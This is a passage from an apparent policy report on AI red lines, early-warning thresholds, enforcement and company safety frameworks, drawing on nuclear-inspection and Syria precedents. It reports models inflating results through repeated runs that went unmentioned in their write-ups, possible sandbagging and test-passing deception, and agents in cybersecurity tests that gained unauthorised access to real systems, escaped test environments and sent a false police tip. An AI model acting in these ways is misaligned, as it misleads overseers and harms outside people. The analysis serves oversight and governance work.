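All of those models predate the second half of 2025. Developers evidently take the possibility seriously. Google DeepMind included a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Epoch AI's experiment shows that a model can also mislead people by appearing more capable than it is. When Sol and Fable 5 failed to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Records of their reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating or confusion. An inspector who relied on the write-ups could have reported that a model had crossed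 the self-improvement line when it had not. Because models can exaggerate their abilities as well as hide them, a regulator cannot correct for dishonesty by assuming that every model is more dangerous than it looks.

The researchers caught the exaggeration because they could read the models' records and check the experiments themselves. This took a lot of human work, but IDAIS had hoped automated testing, with human oversight, would let regulators keep pace with AI development. The more of the testing AI does, the more its honesty matters.

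A test for the deception line can reveal that a model misleads its testers, but a pass doesn't show that the model is honest, because a model that is good at deception could also pass. A model that had thoroughly crossed this line would be the most likely to pass. Developers therefore cannot prove compliance with a clean test record, which is the evidence a regulator would most naturally request. The Beijing plan places the burden of proof on developers, and they may be unable to meet it for this line with behavioural tests alone.

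Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators give more weight to how models behave in tests of deception than to what models report about themselves. They also want more realistic tests, independent testers, and monitoring after release, when a model might do something that no test had prompted. A developer's own government can demand the access needed for this monitoring, but a rival government usually cannot. Monitoring also means waiting for an incident, and Uuk and colleagues warn that in the worst cases people might be unable to detect the incident, trace it to its source or recover from it.

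## Whether a red line leaves enough time to act

Even an accurate test is of little use if the result comes too late. After an AI system crosses a red line, testers have to notice, other experts have to check the result, governments have to decide on a response, and somebody has to carry it out. The red line prevents harm only if all of this happens before the harm occurs. Smoke alarms, for example, save lives because they give most people enough time to leave the house before the fire reaches them.

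### Adding up the delays

An example with invented numbers shows how the delays add up. Suppose inspectors test each leading model every three months. If a model crosses the line the day after a test, they will not find out for three months. Independent laboratories then take two months to confirm the result, governments take six to agree on a response, and the regulator and the company take one to carry it out. By then, 12 months have passed since the model crossed the line.

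Suppose also that serious harm would occur two months after a red line is crossed. A response that began at the crossing would come ten months too late. States could therefore set an early-warning threshold at a lower level of capability that a model would reach ten months before the red line.

A test can measure a model's capability but not how many months it is from the red line, so states have to assume a rate of progress to estimate the time left. If they need to act ten months before the red line is crossed and capability doubles every four months, it will double two and a half times in that period, so the threshold belongs at about 18% of the red-line level. More generally, if the response takes R months, harm occurs H months after the crossing and capability doubles every D months, the threshold belongs at 2^(−(R − H)/D) of that level.

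Setting the threshold at 18% of the red line makes sense only if capability is measured on a scale where it can double. One such scale is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, that this length doubles about every seven months. If the red line were at tasks that take a person 100 hours, the threshold would be at about 18 hours. Exam marks would not work, because a model that scores 60% cannot double its score.

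### When progress jumps

Now suppose that a model has just passed the threshold when its developer finds a method that quadruples its capability. The jump uses up two of the two and a half doublings between the threshold and the red line. At the old rate of progress, the model will cross the red line in two months instead of ten, and harm will follow two months after that. The response still takes 12 months. Inspectors may not have run their next test until a month before the harm, and the independent laboratories would be only halfway through checking it when the harm occurs.

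A jump this large can happen without a breakthrough. If capability doubles every four months on average but a developer finishes a new model only every eight, each model will be four times as capable as the last. Inspectors who tested just the finished models would see only these jumps, so they would also need to test models during training.

States could protect themselves against a fourfold jump by lowering the threshold by a factor of four, to about 4% of the red-line level. A sixteenfold jump would require a threshold of about 1%. A large enough jump would defeat any threshold, and each reduction would bring more harmless models under scrutiny.

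Progress can also speed up without any single leap. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, reports that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and warns that the speed and direction of that improvement might exceed what people can foresee and control. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the two and a half doublings in the example would take six and a half months instead of ten, and the response would come three and a half months late.

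### What states would have to assume

The red line still needs no date, and neither does the threshold once states have chosen it. But to choose the 18%, they have to assume a maximum speed of progress and a maximum size for any jump.

Builders of sea walls make a similar choice when they decide how high a wave the wall must stop, without predicting the year of the next great storm. They can consult long records of past storms, but modern AI has a short history that includes several surprises, such as AlphaFold. A state that doesn't need to forecast its rival's progress can therefore still badly misjudge how fast AI can advance anywhere.

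These assumptions are at least easier to share than intelligence about a rival. American and Chinese scientists could debate the largest plausible jump using published research, without either government revealing what its laboratories had achieved. But published research would leave out any large jump a laboratory had kept secret.

### Saving time

States can also shorten the response, so that they need less warning.

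| Change to the example | Length of response | Warning needed before the red line | Threshold, as a share of the red-line level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 10 months | 18% |
| Monthly tests | 10 months | 8 months | 25% |
| Response agreed beforehand, with no further negotiation | 6 months | 4 months | 50% |
| Monthly tests and an agreed response | 4 months | 2 months | 71% |
| None, but capability doubles every 7 months | 12 months | 10 months | 37% |
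| None, but capability doubles every 2 months | 12 months | 10 months | 3% |

Agreeing on the response beforehand saves the most time, which is a strong practical argument for a tripwire over a promise to consult. In this example, the kind of meeting a group of leaders proposed in September 2026 would only start the six months of negotiation.

Using all the time saved to raise the threshold would be unwise. With the threshold at 50% of the red line, a fourfold jump would take a model to twice the red line. If states kept the threshold at 18%, tested monthly and agreed on the response beforehand, they could respond in four months, which is exactly how long they would have after such a jump. Skipping the confirmation would save another two months, but governments would then act on more false alarms.

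Another option is to require a company to pause training as soon as a model fails its first test, so that the model does not become more capable while laboratories check the result and governments debate it. A pause does little enough harm that a regulator could order it before the result was certain. The pause would also have to cover attempts to improve the model after training, and it would not affect a rival's model unless the rival's government ordered pauses too.

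### Early-warning thresholds in practice

In Venice in 2024, the scientists proposed a rule close to such a pause, under which a state could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before further training. The IDAIS statement gives no levels or deadlines for its early-warning thresholds, so states would have to work out how much time a threshold had to provide. It also suggests one very fast response. Software would check that the assumptions behind a model's safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if somebody used it outside the intended conditions. This would need no meeting, but it would work only while the operator left the software switched on.

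Four months before Venice, Brian Tse of Concordia AI proposed a system of warning and response to ministers in Seoul. According to Concordia AI, an international network covering the main centres of AI development would test models continuously, so that states would know when a model anywhere was approaching a red line. Crossing a threshold would trigger protocols prepared in advance, such as compulsory safety research and human oversight until the system was proven safe. In the example above, continuous testing would remove most of the three months between tests, and the protocols would remove most of the six months of negotiation.

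Companies have an easier problem because they can act without negotiating with anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of their safety policies, quotes one company's plan for an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. If tests are three months apart and capability doubles every four months, the alert threshold should be about 59% of the critical level. An international process as slow as the one in the example would need a much earlier warning.

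### Yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory calls its early-warning thresholds yellow lines. Concordia AI reported that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024 as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that AI safety should improve in proportion to capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) developed the idea later that year, proposing that models below the yellow line need only basic testing and that those above it face stricter safety procedures.

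The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their risk framework in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. It adopts the original framework's yellow and red lines and adapts them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The lines divide models into three zones and cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, among other dangers.

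| Zone | What the developer does in general | What the developer does with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploys the model with standard safety measures | Publishes the weights, documents the model and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Strengthens safeguards and obtains authorisation | Restricts the release or carries it out in stages |
| Red | Takes extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment | Suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again |

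A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can use the time between the yellow and red lines to check who its users are, filter their requests, control where the model runs or withdraw it. Once the developer has published the weights, it can do none of these things. In the example, it could no longer complete the final month of action, so it would have to finish any response before the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only that everyone else prepare for the consequences.

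They therefore want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for others. They also want developers to test how dangerous a model becomes after a skilled attacker retrains it, because retraining may remove its safeguards. Retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored dangerous knowledge that leading "unlearning" methods were meant to remove.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a fixed margin. It considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can withstand. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a vulnerable one. This is reasonable for a product that a company sells country by country, but difficult to apply to a model that people in both societies can download.

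Their attention to society's resilience suggests another way to gain time. If companies that make DNA check each order for dangerous sequences, or if hospitals repair their software faster, an attacker with a capable model may need longer to do serious harm. In the example, delaying the harm from two months after the crossing to six months would raise the threshold from 18% to about 35%. Such defences also work against a rival's secret model, since they do not depend on anyone detecting it. But they help mainly against misuse, and may do less against a system that has escaped human control.

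Tse and colleagues also propose that developers retest a model whenever they materially change its training, design, tools or form of release. Retesting could catch a breakthrough almost at once that scheduled tests can miss for months. But the developer would have to recognise which changes were material, and it might want to avoid the work of another test.

Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Citing the model's potential for misuse, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek published a policy in early December that sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and sets out how the company approves a release, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Sorting models before release starts the review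 earlier, which matters a great deal for a company that often publishes its weights.

The time between crossing one line and the next may already be shrinking. When the Shanghai researchers first applied their framework, in July 2025, they found that no leading model had crossed a red line. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These indices measure risk rather than capability, so the doubling calculation does not apply to them directly, but a severalfold rise is a bad sign for any plan that depends on gradual change.

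### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to solve a similar problem for decades. It inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons and tries to detect missing nuclear material in time for other governments to respond. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a country could make a bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time" a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

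Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared these conversion times with the IAEA's goals for detecting a diversion. The goals below, which he quoted, apply to countries where the IAEA has not ruled out hidden nuclear material or activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
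| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its conversion times on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the country has already built the necessary facilities, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every other part of the bomb. Under its traditional inspection criteria, the agency assumed that it could not rule out this ability in any country, whatever it knew about that country. Inspectors could therefore set their schedule without forecasting any country's weapons programme. The agency has since begun to tailor its inspections to each country, and Cochran notes that it may accept slower detection where it is satisfied that nothing is hidden.

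Even these deadlines do not guarantee enough time to act. Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time for the same material, and for metal it is about three times as long. In the worst case, a country could finish the bomb parts before inspectors noticed that anything was missing. Cochran thought the estimate of 7 to 10 days was realistic, because by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that detection within that time would still leave too little time for diplomacy, or even for the agency's staff to report to its governors and the governors to report to the UN Security Council. Inspections were also less frequent than the goals required, because the agency was short of resources and member countries resisted.

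The system can be useful even if it fails this strict test. Few countries would have everything else ready, and the estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter countries from trying, though it admits that it cannot measure the effect. Governments can gain time by restricting what material a country holds, since turning low-enriched uranium into a weapon takes months, while turning plutonium metal into one may take days.

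Diplomats often discuss this in terms of breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it stopped observing its limits. For Iran at the end of 2021, it was perhaps as little as a month. Newer technology can shorten it considerably. An older gaseous diffusion plant switched from making reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium would take months to reach full production, but a centrifuge plant would take only hours.

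Centrifuges are also easier to hide. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant able to make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 75 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw in a data centre. Centrifuges thus left less time to act and made cheating harder to detect, and an algorithmic breakthrough could do the same in AI. In the 1990s, inspectors regained some of their ability to detect cheating by analysing particles from surfaces inside declared plants, which can reveal secret production of highly enriched uranium there.

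### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no unit of measurement comparable to a kilogram of plutonium, which is the same in every country and lets physicists calculate how much a bomb needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that companies use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. Two models with the same score could pose very different dangers if one could use laboratory equipment and the other could only answer questions.

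People can disagree about where to set a threshold even when it is a physical quantity. Cochran and his colleagues wanted to cut the IAEA's significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their present values, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium rather than the IAEA's 8 kg. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the chronically underfunded agency could hardly afford. Any change is therefore politically difficult. States that set an AI threshold too high might find it equally hard to lower, especially once companies had built businesses on systems just below it.

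Inspectors also know roughly which steps lie between a stock of uranium and a bomb, and they can check their estimates against what happened in 1945. Nobody can list the steps between today's best AI model and a loss of control, or say how long each would take. The example assumes two months between crossing the line and harm, but the gap could be two years or an afternoon. To copy the IAEA's pessimistic assumption that a rival has finished every step except the last, a planner would need to know what the last step is.

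The IAEA plans for countries that divert small amounts of nuclear material over a long period and for those that take a significant quantity all at once. Thresholds for AI must also allow for both steady progress and sudden jumps. But a country that steals 8 kg of plutonium in one night still needs days to shape it, and researchers have found no such minimum delay for AI. A thief who copies a model's weights, unlike one who steals plutonium, leaves nothing missing from the inventory and can make as many more copies as he likes.

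The nuclear inspection system was also easier to impose because it mainly inspects countries that had given up nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their facilities to open to the IAEA. An AI agreement could not make the same exception, because American and Chinese laboratories are the most likely to reach an early-warning threshold first.

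## What governments and companies do when a line is crossed

An inspector who finds a violation in time still cannot make a government respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, when the nuclear powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests.

### Iklé's question

Most of the debate then was about how to detect a secret test. Iklé pointed out that a government thinking of cheating will also consider what would happen if it were caught. It will not be deterred if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, 2001). Iklé had made much the same argument in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

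Iklé found a weakness in each possible reaction. International condemnation soon fades. Sanctions worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may not want to impose them if that would endanger policies that matter more to it. It could take what Iklé called restorative measures, such as resuming its own tests, but these would only return both sides to where they would have been without a treaty. A country that cheated would therefore gain if it went undetected and be no worse off than without a treaty if it was caught. For this reason, Iklé thought the injured country must be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, though he was not optimistic that it would be.

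The bet could be even better for a government that broke a ban on AI self-improvement. Its rival could respond by lifting its own ban, but if progress were too fast for it to catch up, the cheat would stay ahead even after being caught. (If progress is slow and uneven, as Mazarr expects, Iklé's version of the bet is closer to the truth.)

Forty years after Iklé's article, governments had many more treaties, inspectors and kinds of sanctions. Yet Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Countries not threatened by a violation had little reason to help punish it. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states in Iraq's. Many allies had also come to doubt American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using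 chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts adds that some probably found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to impose penalties.

An AI system that escaped human control might threaten everyone, which ought to make a coalition easier to assemble. But the evidence would often be a test result, which governments could dispute even more easily than traces of a chemical weapon.

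### The American red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria's civil war was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. He said that crossing it would change his calculus and have enormous consequences, but he did not specify what amount would count or what the consequences would be.

The first reported attacks were small. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin. The White House said it wanted firmer proof. In June it said it was now confident, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more military support.

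On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, though other estimates were much lower. Obama prepared air strikes, but on 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later he decided to ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014.

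Obama's critics regard this as the standard example of an empty threat, because Syria crossed the line he had drawn and he did not strike. They say other governments learned that American red lines were negotiable. Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of the decision. His defenders argue that bombing could not have destroyed the stockpile, whereas the threat of bombing led Syria to disarm, which it was unlikely to do otherwise.

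Later events count against both readings. Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons, and in April 2017 its air force killed more than 80 people with sarin. Within three days, President Donald Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the air base the attack had come from. A year later, government forces used chlorine in the town of Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. Quick punishment did not stop the attacks either, although it may have made them rarer.

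The Syrian red line required no forecast, and by late August 2013 few Western officials doubted that Syria had crossed it. The delay came from the things Iklé's violator relies on. In the spring, officials doubted the evidence, partly because they remembered the mistaken intelligence on Iraq. By the summer, the allies were divided, Russia was protecting Syria at the UN Security Council, and American voters did not want another war. Syria had also begun with small attacks, and the red line's wording, "a whole bunch", left it unclear whether they counted. These obstacles protected a weak state that had used a banned weapon on civilians. Acting against an American or Chinese AI laboratory would probably be harder, because it would have a nuclear power behind it and might not have hurt anyone.

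### What the companies promised in Seoul

No international red line on AI is in force, so no government has had to enforce one. The closest evidence of what happens when a line is crossed comes from AI companies, which have set their own thresholds and, in some cases, reached them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Before the next summit, in February 2025, each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The second promise resembles a tripwire with a severe response, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The commitments carried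 no penalty.

| Company and framework | Main thresholds | What a crossing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version of July 2026 | Two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons; AI that could sabotage important work; automated research | Safeguards the company has planned; a delay only in some circumstances |
| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | "High" and "critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the high level, and during development at the critical level |
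| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with earlier alert thresholds | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |

The companies have often acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons development and the theft of the model's weights, although it had not determined that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. In August, Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 had reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies' willingness to act without certainty is more encouraging than the Syrian case, but acting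 was also much easier for them, because they could filter some users' requests, guard the weights more closely and still sell the product.

All three frameworks leave the company some freedom if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That version also stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and extended its reviews to some large-scale internal uses of AI.

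### How Anthropic rewrote its promises

Anthropic's framework has the best-documented history because the company publishes a list of changes with each version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication leads to more tests, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | Looser |
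| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of further improvement, instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two separate thresholds for automated research | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Plans and conditional promises take the place of a promise to pause; regular risk reports, with outside review | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
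| April 2026 | An independent trust that helps oversee the company can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research does not count AI that merely makes up for a slowdown | Looser |

The first change concerns replication, the subject of one of the Beijing lines. Under Anthropic's original tripwire, a model that reached a set threshold for replication would automatically have required higher safety standards. The company removed this automatic response because it decided that replication at that level was not dangerous enough to justify it. The Fudan studies, in which modest models copied themselves without anyone losing control, suggest that Anthropic was right about the danger. But the removal also shows that a company can abolish a tripwire on reasonable grounds before anything sets it off.

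Other changes followed from practical problems. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one set of tests had finished three days late and that some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve their methods. The change on insiders took effect about a week before Anthropic introduced the security standard with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users misusing the model, not from a few employees stealing it.

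The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mattered most. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic will not commit to carrying out the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research.

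The employee who led the rewrite took responsibility for it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that this was Anthropic's fault. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it silently later. He agreed with another commentator that the company had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause".

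Anthropic's reasoning is much the same as the US government's when it worries about losing its lead to a rival that cheats. It is a fair argument for a rule that binds everybody, but any developer can use it at any time, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor to point to.

Anthropic retained two promises to delay a highly capable model. Under one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, provided it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Under the other, it will delay until its safety measures match those of its competitors, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Both promises therefore need advance warning, because a developer without inside knowledge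 of its rivals will seldom have the evidence that would oblige it to delay.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the company rule closest to a red line on self-improvement. Models meet it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the threshold is two years' progress in one, or about an 81-fold gain.

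The July revision narrowed the second condition. If progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its previous rate, research would be twice as fast as without AI. The threshold would still not be met, because the overall rate would not have changed. Anthropic argued that such a trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

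In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but warned that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), and METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to the private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

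METR's review appeared on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for faster progress. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document in which a company about to sell shares describes its business and risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on the general pace of its work and the models it expected to build, not on how existing models had performed. A day before the amendment, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

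Anthropic used a forecast to declare the best-known crossing of a self-improvement threshold so far. It could make that forecast because it knew its unreleased models and its rate of progress. A foreign government would know neither, and even METR, which had unusual access, could say only that an earlier crossing was plausible. If METR's suspicion was correct, the crossing came almost four months before the announcement.

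Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans at that level to attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results subject to outside review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that developers be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed attackers nor their own chief executives could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

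Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering. On the eve of the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Then on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

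Anthropic's pause is a more serious step than most critics of voluntary policies would have predicted, and it required some sacrifice from a newly listed company. But Anthropic chose to pause and can end the pause whenever it likes. Pausing general release also does not in itself prevent a developer from using its models for its own research, which is where self-improvement would happen.

### The agents that went out of bounds

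In the summer of 2026, AI agents also did things that their testers had not authorised. These incidents tested a different kind of response, because someone had to notice what the agents had done.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

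The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes. They declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI was running the test, so it didn't need anyone's permission to act. It told the public a week later.

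An hour is fast, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. In several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being alert. The incidents also raised the kind of doubt Iklé described. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

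Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

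Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing parts of their work, but neither was stopping.

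On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and got round restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cases.

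On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

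| Disclosure | Who noticed | Time from the first event | First response | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months before it noticed | Stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day | Anthropic |
| AISI, 4 August | AISI's security team | About three days before it noticed | Ended all runs within an hour | AISI |
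| Anthropic, 9 October (the Philadelphia case) | Anthropic | 81 days before the police knew | Turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations | Anthropic |

Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It said it would keep internet access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This response was stronger than the one in August, which concentrated on cybersecurity tests, even though the behaviour this time was milder.

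In the two earlier sets of incidents, people acted within a day or so of noticing, far faster than governments did over Syria. They could also order the tests to stop, and they lost little by doing so. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed, because nobody was looking. A rival government would have been in a worse position, because it would have had to learn of these events from the organisations concerned, which chose what to publish and when.

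### Responses fixed in advance

Iklé's violator hopes that its opponents will hesitate. An automatic consequence gives them less opportunity to do so. Diplomats tried to create one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the deal, a participant could complain that Iran was in serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China.

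The case for automation is already strong for small responses with little downside. After July, Anthropic built a monitor for its tests that can detect when a model is trying to break out. It blocks the action before it takes effect, faster than any committee could, then ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use too long.

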